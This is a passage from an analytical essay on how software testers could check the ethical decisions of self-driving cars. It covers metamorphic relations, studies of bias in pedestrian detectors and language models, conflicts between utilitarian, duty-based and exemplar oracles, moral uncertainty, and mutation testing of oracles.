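Because the inequalities are strict, a car that stops in time and hits neither the human nor the animal fails, since both probabilities are 0 and 0 is not less than 0. The formula needs to state that it applies only to unavoidable collisions. Even then it is a weak requirement, because a car that must hit exactly one of the two passes when it hits the human in 49% of runs (our arithmetic). A tester who believes that human life has priority should instead fail any run in which the car hit the human but could have hit only the animal.

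The evidence for protecting the law-abiding is also weak. Tang and colleagues cite a survey in which a car had to hit either a girl crossing on red straight ahead or an elderly woman crossing on green in the other lane. Of the respondents, 86% chose to drive straight on and hit the girl. They may have wanted to protect the person who obeyed the rules, or they may have preferred not to swerve.

### Are the relations metamorphic?

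Chen and colleagues' 2018 definition requires a metamorphic relation to involve at least two different inputs. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 doesn't qualify, because a tester can check it with a single x. The fewest-casualties relation doesn't qualify either. If a car faces two people in one lane and five in the other and hits the five, a tester can fail it from the trace of that one run, using the smaller number, n₁, as a reference value.

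The relations about animals and law-abiding pedestrians also describe a single scenario. The tester has to run it many times to estimate the probabilities. Under this definition, repeating the same input doesn't make a relation metamorphic, so strictly only the equal treatment relation qualifies.

Metamorphic testing is attractive when nobody agrees on the right answer, but the other three relations assume part of that answer. Anyone who uses them has to defend the claims that the number of people at risk should affect the decision and that people who cross on red deserve less protection. These relations can, however, detect a car that consistently does the wrong thing, which the equal-treatment relation can't.

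### A child, an adult and a boar

Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving system built into VIRES VTD, a commercial driving simulator. They started the car at a high speed, such as 100 km/h, to make a collision unavoidable. In one scenario, a woman stood on a zebra crossing directly ahead of the car and a girl on the same crossing in the left lane. The car tended to hit the girl. In another scenario, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

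They present these as typical violations but don't give the number of runs, any failure rates, or how far away the crossing was. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 51 metres to stop at the UN driver model's full braking of 0.774 g, not counting its reaction time (our arithmetic). If the car had more room than that, its main fault was failing to stop, whoever it hit.

The equal-treatment relation compares two scenarios, so the collision with the girl doesn't violate it by itself. The car may swerve left around whatever is in front of it. To find out, the tester can swap the woman and the girl while keeping the positions, walking speeds and everything else the same. The table shows what three hypothetical cars would do.

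| Ahead | Left lane | Car that always swerves left | Car that spares adults | Car that fails to detect children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | girl | hits the girl | hits the girl | hits the girl |
| girl | woman | hits the woman | hits the girl | hits the girl |
| girl | girl | hits the girl on the left | brakes and hits one girl | hits the girl ahead without braking |

Three cars behave alike in the scenario that Tang and colleagues describe: one always swerves left, one detects children and sacrifices them, and one doesn't detect children. Swapping the two pedestrians identifies the car that always swerves left, which may drive badly but treats everyone equally. Putting a girl in both places then distinguishes the other two cars. The boar scenario needs the same swap.

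### Did the car choose?

A car can't decide to sacrifice a pedestrian it hasn't detected. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, counting only people who were large enough in the image and barely obscured. On average, the proportion of children the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the proportion of adults. The gap between men and women was only 1.19% overall, but at night the detectors missed more women than men.

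These detectors weren't part of the simulator's driving system, so the study doesn't explain why its car hit the girl, but it shows that a car can protect people unequally even if nobody programmed it to consider age. A violation of equal treatment in the exchanged runs therefore reveals unequal protection but doesn't establish that the software favors adults. The unequal protection is objectionable either way, but engineers need to know its cause. They can look for it by giving the decision software perfect data about everyone on the road.

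A car that can't recognise age has one less way to violate equal treatment, but a car that can't tell people from boars has no way to put people first. If it always swerves left, it hits whichever is on the left. When that is the person, the car hasn't chosen the boar over the person, but whoever put it on public roads chose to deploy a car that can't tell them apart.

Good driving sometimes requires the car to respond to a protected feature. Several experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted cars to give priority to vulnerable road users. A considerate driver slows down earlier for a child, who may run into the road, and waits longer for someone who crosses slowly. An oracle that requires equal treatment would fail this driver because the traces from the two runs differ. A tester could instead compare the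 risk to each pedestrian and allow the car to behave differently if this keeps the risks equal.

### When the relations conflict

Suppose two pedestrians are crossing on green in one lane, three are crossing on red in the other, and the car must hit one group. No car can satisfy both the fewest-casualties relation, which requires it to hit the two, and the relation that protects the law-abiding, which requires it to hit the three in more than half of the runs.

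Tang and colleagues partly avoid this conflict by comparing numbers only when all other attributes are the same in both lanes, which excludes this scenario from the fewest-casualties relation. But they set no such condition for protecting the law-abiding, so under that relation the car should hit the three who crossed on red, even if there were thirty of them. A tester who applies the condition to both relations gets no answer, and should report an inconclusive verdict or ask the stakeholders which relation takes priority.

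A single relation can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose one pedestrian is in the car's lane. The other lane is empty but ends at a wall, and hitting the wall would kill the car's two passengers. The smaller number of people in a lane is 0, so the relation allows no casualties. If the passengers count as casualties, the car fails whatever it does.

### Testing language models on pedestrians

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better controlled test of equal treatment, using everyday decisions instead of unavoidable crashes. The study tested language models, which some researchers use to make driving decisions. The team first used an image-reading model, Qwen-3-VL, to describe street images in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender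 and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. For each scene, they wrote versions that differed only in how the text described the pedestrian, for example by gender, age, religion or disability, and had the language models decide whether the car should stop.

Qwen-3, a small model that could run inside a car, stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender was not indicated. The differences were smaller for other models. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, and most differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

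Qwen-3 stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed, which is the most striking figure but harder to interpret. The scene already describes someone trying to cross, so adding "paralysed" makes the text odd, and the model may have treated this person as someone who wasn't going to walk into the road. In that case, the word changes the traffic situation as well as a protected feature. The researchers also described the pedestrian as a wheelchair user, which is a cleaner test.

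Comparing percentages can also hide violations. Suppose a model stops for the woman but not the man in 50 scenes, and for the man but not the woman in another 50. It stops equally often for both, yet it has violated equal treatment 100 times. Because every scene appears in every version, a tester can directly count the scenes where the model's decision changes.

For models that take images, Yoldas and colleagues couldn't find photographs that differed only in the pedestrian, so they had each model label the person's characteristics and compared its decisions across those labels. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it labelled as fair-skinned and none of those it labelled as dark-skinned. The researchers acknowledge that this method is less robust, because other things in the scenes may differ too. A simulator would avoid the problem, since the tester can replace the pedestrian and leave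 the street unchanged. It would also show whether a car acts on such answers, which the study did not test.

### A consistent but bad driver

One image model in the study, LLaVA-NeXT, stopped only about 1% of the time for the typical group, even in scenes where it had classified the pedestrian as needing the car to stop. A model that never stopped for anyone would pass every test of equal treatment, and so would a car that blocked every ambulance.

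Adding the other three relations doesn't solve this. A car might never brake at a crossing and instead always steer towards the animal, the smaller group or the people crossing on red. It would pass all four relations as long as they don't conflict, even when braking would have spared everybody. As printed, two of the relations also fail a car that does brake in time. The tester therefore needs a separate check for avoidable collisions, which again requires a reference action.

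Comparing two runs can test the parts of an ethical theory that concern consistency. A Kantian who objects to making exceptions for oneself could require a car to give way to other vehicles whether or not they come from its own manufacturer. But a comparison can't test the duty not to kill, because a car that kills someone in both runs would pass.

A utilitarian counts each person's welfare equally and holds that adding people to the car's path should never make the car more likely to take that path. These requirements don't determine how many damaged cars would justify delaying a patient. A virtue ethicist could check whether a car lets others merge as readily on an empty street as it does in front of a police officer. Both a considerate car and one that never lets anybody in would pass this test, because each behaves the same way in both runs.

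## When the three oracles disagree, and what a verdict shows

An oracle built from an ethical theory gives a verdict on whether a car should endanger a pedestrian to help a patient, but an oracle built from another theory may give a different one. Consistency checks don't settle the question.

In the kerb case, mounting the kerb carries a 1% risk of killing a pedestrian, and blocking the ambulance lowers the patient's chance of survival by 3 percentage points. The table shows our own calculations, using a tolerance ε below 1 and the 2023 paper's values for the deontological oracle. If the duty forbids even imposing the risk, mounting the kerb gets −2, the same value as hitting somebody.

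| Oracle | Mounts, hits nobody | Mounts, kills the pedestrian | Blocks the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, by expected value | pass | pass | fail |
| Duty not to hit people | pass | fail | fail, unless mounting would have killed |
| Duty not to impose the risk | fail | fail | pass |
| Exemplar who mounts | pass | pass | fail |
| Exemplar who waits | fail | fail | pass |

The utilitarian oracle and the duty not to hit people give different verdicts on the run in which the pedestrian dies, because the utilitarian verdict depends on the risk and the duty-based verdict depends on the result. If the utilitarian oracle used actual outcomes, it would fail the car in that run too, unless the patient would also have died. The disagreement is about whether to judge the car before or after the outcome is known, and either theory could do either.

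The duty not to impose the risk departs further from utilitarianism, because under it the patient's gain can't offset the pedestrian's danger. If a tester removes the patient from the utilitarian sum, mounting scores −1 and blocking 0, so the reference action changes from mounting to blocking. A tester who adopts this duty also needs a limit on permissible risk, since all driving endangers somebody slightly. Mounting the kerb breaches a limit of 0.1% but not one of 2%.

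The two exemplars differ only in whose driving the tester recorded. A paramedic might mount the kerb and a school-bus driver might wait.

### Reaching one decision

Mousavi lists "conflicts with deontological theory" among the utilitarian oracle's problems but offers no way to resolve these conflicts. Publishing all three verdicts hides nothing and suits a tool for negotiation, but a regulator has to grant or refuse a permit, and a company can advertise whichever oracle its car passed.

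Requiring a car to satisfy every oracle can make the test impossible to pass. If the car mounts the kerb, it fails under the duty not to impose the risk, and if it blocks the ambulance, it fails under the utilitarian oracle. Another rule is to fail a car only when it fails under every oracle. This suits a minimum standard, because it still fails a car that blocks an ambulance beside a free space, which is wrong under all three theories. However, it passes the car at the kerb whichever choice it makes.

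Another approach is to weight each theory by how likely it is to be correct. Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty, and Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied it to driverless cars in 2017. If cᵢ is the tester's credence in theory i and Vᵢ(a) is the value that theory gives to action a, the combined value is

V(a) = c₁V₁(a) + c₂V₂(a) + …

Suppose the tester has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in the duty not to impose the risk (illustrative figures). Mounting scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.4, and blocking scores 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × (−1) = −2.2, so mounting wins. But the scale of the deontological values is arbitrary, because neither theory fixes it relative to the utilitarian scale. If the tester multiplies the deontological values by 10, the combined scores become −8.6 and −5.8, and blocking wins. Any multiplier above 3 gives the same reversal.

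One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that its best and worst options differ by 1. With only two options, the theory with more credence then wins, and the car should mount. But adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse this verdict. Suppose the car could also drive into the bus queue that distorted the tolerance, killing ten people, and that this scores −1,000 for the utilitarian and −20 for the deontologist. The gap between mounting and blocking then shrinks to 0.002 of the utilitarian range but only to 0.053 of the deontological one, so blocking wins (our arithmetic).

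Following only the most probable theory avoids comparing values across theories, but the verdict then depends on how the tester counts theories. If the 60% for utilitarianism is split into 30% for its act version and 30% for its rule version, deontology becomes the most probable. Absolute duties are also a problem for the weighted sum, because if breaking one has infinite disvalue, a credence of 1% in that duty outweighs everything else.

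### A mixed theory

A tester could also use a single theory that includes several kinds of moral reason. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car. The worse their injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a valence, a weight that reflects how much society expects the car to protect them. A rule called a "moral profile" combines claims and valences into a decision.

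Claims and valences can favor different people. A helmet reduces a motorcyclist's likely injury, so a car that based its decisions only on claims would tend to hit the rider with the helmet, which gives riders a reason not to wear one. Giving helmet wearers a higher valence corrects this but makes the car appear to punish everyone else.

Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. A "risk-averse altruist" car favours the person with the highest valence as long as the risk to its passenger isn't severe. A "threshold egoist" car favours its passenger as long as the risk to somebody with a higher valence isn't severe. They call a collision severe when the change of speed exceeds 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.78 m/s for people in a car that crashes head-on.

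Suppose the car must either hit a pedestrian with a high valence at 8 m/s or hit a wall at 9 m/s. Both harms are severe, so neither profile's condition holds. If each profile then switches to protecting the other party, the altruist car hits the pedestrian and the egoist car hits the wall, so a tester can't reliably predict a car's behavior from the name of its profile.

In the kerb case the theory might never be applied, because the car starts ethical deliberation only when every action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. Only harm from a collision counts, so the patient has no claim. Blocking the ambulance also breaks none of the sample traffic rules, which forbid driving on the pavement but don't cover ambulances. A tester could add a claim for the patient, measured by the risk of death. The patient's 3% would then outweigh the claims of five pedestrians at 1% each, because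 the theory doesn't add up different people's claims. A utilitarian would total the pedestrians' risk at 5% and block the ambulance.

Evans and colleagues want a procedure that can accommodate several moral positions and help evaluate whether the public would accept the car's decisions. They don't claim to define what morality requires of a car. A pass would show that the car followed the profile its designers chose.

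### Five ethical settings in the same crashes

In the University of Sheffield doctoral thesis *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) built a simulated car with five ethical settings for its user to choose from. Each setting ranks the same eight concerns. The utilitarian setting gives first priority to harming the fewest people, and the distributive justice setting to doing people the least damage. The Kantian and altruist settings start with people outside the car, and the egoist setting starts with the passengers. Every setting ranks animals and objects last.

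The car travelled at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and tried to brake first. When there wasn't enough time, it could turn left, turn right or keep its direction.

| Scenario | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
|---|---|---|
| I: pedestrian ahead, free lane on the left | turn left, hit nobody | turn left, hit nobody |
| II: pedestrian ahead, another to the side, oncoming vehicle | keep direction, hit a pedestrian | turn left, hit the other vehicle |
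| IIIA: one passenger, two pedestrians | turn right, hit a parked car | turn right, hit a parked car |
| IIIB: two passengers, one pedestrian | keep direction, hit the pedestrian | turn right, hit a parked car |

Five theories produced only two patterns of behaviour, and a tester couldn't tell the utilitarian car from the egoist one by their manoeuvres. In scenario IIIA, the two cars behaved the same way partly because a legal constraint switched off the egoist setting when pedestrians outnumbered passengers.

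The utilitarian car's choice in scenario IIIB is hard to defend on utilitarian grounds. It ran over one pedestrian to spare two passengers a collision with a parked car, because its ranking puts the number of people harmed above how badly they are hurt. As an illustration, if the pedestrian had a 30% chance of dying and each passenger a 1% chance, the expected deaths would be 0.30 for going straight and 0.02 for turning into the parked car.

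Even the count of people is doubtful. In scenario IIIB, the distributive-justice setting counted three people as affected if the car kept its direction, apparently the pedestrian and both passengers, and two if it turned. The utilitarian setting treated keeping direction as harming only the pedestrian. With the distributive-justice count, it would also have turned. The same holds in scenario II, where the counts were three for going straight and two for turning left. The two settings seem to disagree because of how the program counts people rather than because of a difference between Bentham and Rawls.

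Millan Blanquel attributes the matching results to the small number of manoeuvres and argues that the car's reasoning matters more than the resulting manoeuvre. The program printed its reasoning on a console, where she could check it against the ranking. A tester who treats the car as a black box can't make this check because the reasoning isn't visible.

### Agreement in verdict and agreement in reason

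*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) models moral theories in software, and its utilitarian and egoist models also agree in one case. A runaway train is heading for five people, and the system controlling the track can divert it towards one worker. The utilitarian model diverts the train because fewer people die. The egoist model, which represents the train company's interests, diverts it because five deaths would make a worse headline. The Kantian and divine-command models both leave the train on its course, also for different reasons.

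The formula for the deontological oracle makes such coincidences inevitable. If a theory completely ranks a finite set of actions, anyone can turn the ranking into an objective function by scoring the worst action 0, the next 1, and so on. Choosing the action with the highest Obj then reproduces every verdict. Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory, because it makes a list of duties look like a way of producing the best result.

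Philosophers disagree about how much it proves that a consequentialist value function can reproduce another theory's verdicts. Douglas Portmore holds that consequentialism can match the verdicts of any plausible rival by ranking outcomes suitably, though the ranking may have to depend on who acts. Suppose a car must not hit one person even to stop two other cars from each hitting somebody. Its value function must rank one death that it causes as worse than two deaths that others cause, and the other cars need different functions. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that consequentialism would be empty if every theory counted as a version of it, and that a consequentialist needs one ranking of outcomes for all agents.

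Testers can leave the label to philosophers, but the technique limits what a pass can show. In the kerb table, the utilitarian oracle and the exemplar who mounts give the same three verdicts. The exemplar who waits and the duty not to impose the risk also match each other. A car that passes has chosen an action that several theories would rank highly, but it may have done so for a reason that none of them supports.

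Varying the circumstances helps only a little to tell the oracles apart. If the verdict on blocking changes with the patient's condition, that rules out the plain deontological template. But a deontologist can split "blocking" into separate actions by condition, which makes the two oracles indistinguishable again.

Researchers who test language models face a similar problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. ETHICS is a widely cited set of questions whose subjects include deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that it doesn't measure adherence to these theories. The deontology questions are about rules, the utilitarian ones about which of two situations is more pleasant, and the virtue questions about character traits. But rule utilitarians care about rules too,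 and every plausible theory includes some account of character. The theories differ in what they treat as fundamental, for example whether a rule holds because following it does the most good, and the questions don't test this.

The two critics, both trained philosophers, also relabelled 100 random items from each of the three categories. They disagreed with the original answer in 19% of the utilitarian pairs, and they found that 18% of the deontology items could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. With a sample of 100, the true rate of disagreement on the utilitarian pairs could be about 13% to 28% (our arithmetic). The critics' labels are also judgements. The argument about structure doesn't depend on these figures.

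It applies to driving oracles almost unchanged. The deontological oracle checks whether the car follows a list of duties, which a rule utilitarian might have written. The virtue-ethical oracle checks whether the car behaves like a chosen driver, whom a utilitarian might have chosen for having few accidents. "Duty-list oracle" and "model-driver oracle" would be more accurate names. Testing the car can't show why each duty is on the list, so a tester who wants to examine the theory itself has to ask the people who wrote the list.

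### Can a dilemma validate a car's decisions?

LaCroix objects to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks, meaning a set of cases with a score for performance. His argument has four steps:

1. To validate a decision procedure with test cases, a researcher needs to know the correct answer to each case.
2. A moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer, because philosophers design dilemmas to be hard. They compare people's reactions to similar cases and look for whatever explains the difference.
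3. Researchers therefore fill the gap with survey data, such as the majority's choice in the Moral Machine.
4. A survey measures what people think, so a high score shows agreement with the respondents, which is a different thing from acting ethically.

So a good score on dilemmas can't validate a car's ethics. LaCroix considers the reply that there may be no moral facts, in which case public acceptance is the closest anyone can get. He accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but calls this irrelevant because researchers often present measurements of opinion as measurements of ethics. He worries that companies could then sell a car as "ethical" because of its score.

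The second step is the easiest to attack, because some cases with the form of a dilemma are easy to judge. Hardly anyone thinks a car should run over a pedestrian to avoid denting a door. LaCroix would probably say that such a case isn't a dilemma. That may be right, but then his argument still allows testers to use many unavoidable collisions.

He also concedes that dilemmas could validate a procedure if people had established which theory is correct, for example a utilitarian calculation. A tester can use a weaker version of this concession, because once a residents' association has written down its ethical model, a case has a correct answer under that model, even if the model is wrong.

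Dilemmas can also show what a system does, even without a correct answer to compare it with. The results of scenario IIIB show that a car on the "utilitarian" setting would run over a pedestrian to spare two passengers a collision with a parked car. A buyer or a regulator would want to know that before deciding whether it was right.

### Everyday driving

In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to LaCroix, the software apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash involved no moral dilemma, and a benchmark of dilemmas would have missed the fault because the car is given the identity of whoever is in the road.

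The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in the same year that the ethics of driverless cars lies largely in mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing or turning across traffic. One reason is that these situations are so frequent. To illustrate, suppose each of 10,000 cars overtakes 20 cyclists a day and leaves slightly too little room, which adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death each time. That makes 73 million passes and about seven extra deaths a year. A genuine dilemma that occurs once a year in the same fleet might decide one or two deaths.

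Everyday driving choices also create or prevent emergencies. In Ethical Valence Theory, a separate program designed for performance and efficiency handles normal driving. A car could therefore approach a crossing too fast and begin its ethical deliberation when it was too late to stop. An oracle that tests only the deliberation would pass the car.

Ordinary scenarios are easier to judge because the three theories usually agree about them, for example that a car should leave a cyclist enough room. Testers can't use scenarios like this to tell the theories apart, but a regulator rarely needs to. Testers still need some hard cases to find out how a car trades one harm against another, because ordinary driving may never require it to choose.

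### Checking the oracle

An oracle is software too, and it can wrongly pass or fail a run. A tester can estimate how often this happens by comparing the oracle's verdicts with those of human reviewers on runs that nobody used to set the oracle's values or tolerance. Otherwise, good agreement may show only that the tester fitted the oracle to those runs.

Suppose reviewers judge 200 held-out runs and fail 40 of them. The oracle passes 6 of those 40 and fails 8 of the other 160 (illustrative figures). It agrees with the reviewers in 93% of runs, but an oracle that passes everything would agree in 80%. The oracle passes 15% of the bad runs and fails 5% of the good ones, and these separate rates are more informative than overall agreement. The tester should also measure how often the reviewers agree with each other, because an oracle can't be expected to match reviewers who contradict one another.

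Deliberately faulty driving software provides another check. In mutation testing, a tester plants small faults in copies of a program and counts how many of these copies, called mutants, the tests catch. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes planting the faults in messages between parts of the driving software, for example by hiding an obstacle from the planner for one second. A mutant can change the steering without making the car less safe, so Shin separates these "weakly killed" mutants from those that break a safety rule. Random variation in the simulator complicates the count, because two runs of the unaltered software can also differ. The method is meant to show whether a set of scenarios is thorough enough, but the paper reports no experiments. If the tests miss a dangerous mutant, either the scenarios never triggered the fault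 or the oracle failed to detect it, and the tester can usually tell which from the trace.

In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) combined both checks. They collected 126 measures of driving quality from research on human drivers and had 63 people rate videos of a simulated self-driving car. From the 26 measures that best matched the ratings, they built small oracles, some using only two measures. The oracles caught 73% to 100% of the mutants and raised false alarms in 0% to 7% of cases.

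Even with a false-alarm rate of 7%, most alarms can be false. If one run in a hundred is bad and the oracle catches every bad run, only about one alarm in eight is correct (our arithmetic). The choice of oracle also matters when ethics is not in dispute. A poster abstract published by ICSE (2020), a software engineering conference, reports that existing driving oracles can rank the same vehicles significantly differently.

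An ethical oracle needs its own faulty drivers. The table shows our own working of how the three templates would probably treat four of them. It assumes that the utilitarian sum includes the patient and that the virtue-ethical oracle uses the one-way test.

| Faulty driver | Deontological | Utilitarian | Virtue-ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all ambulance messages | caught | caught | caught |
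| Clips a cyclist, then makes way correctly | missed | caught | caught |
| Never lets anyone merge | missed | missed if the delays are small | missed if the exemplar ever refuses |
| Blocks ambulances only when the delay is harmless | caught | missed | caught if the exemplar makes way |

A utilitarian would deny that the last driver is faulty, so counting it as a miss would penalise the utilitarian oracle for applying its theory. To compare oracles from different theories, testers should use drivers that every stakeholder considers faulty. They can use disputed drivers to check whether an oracle follows its own ethical model.

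Neither the 2023 paper nor Mousavi's slides report a check of this kind on the ethical oracles, although Jahangirova co-wrote the paper. She returned to the method in a keynote, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, again for driving quality. Helou and colleagues' comparison of a rulebook with 65 annotators comes closer to ethics, since some of its rules protect pedestrians. But they planted no faults, and they asked annotators which of two drives was more reasonable. An annotator could therefore prefer one drive and still think that both should fail.
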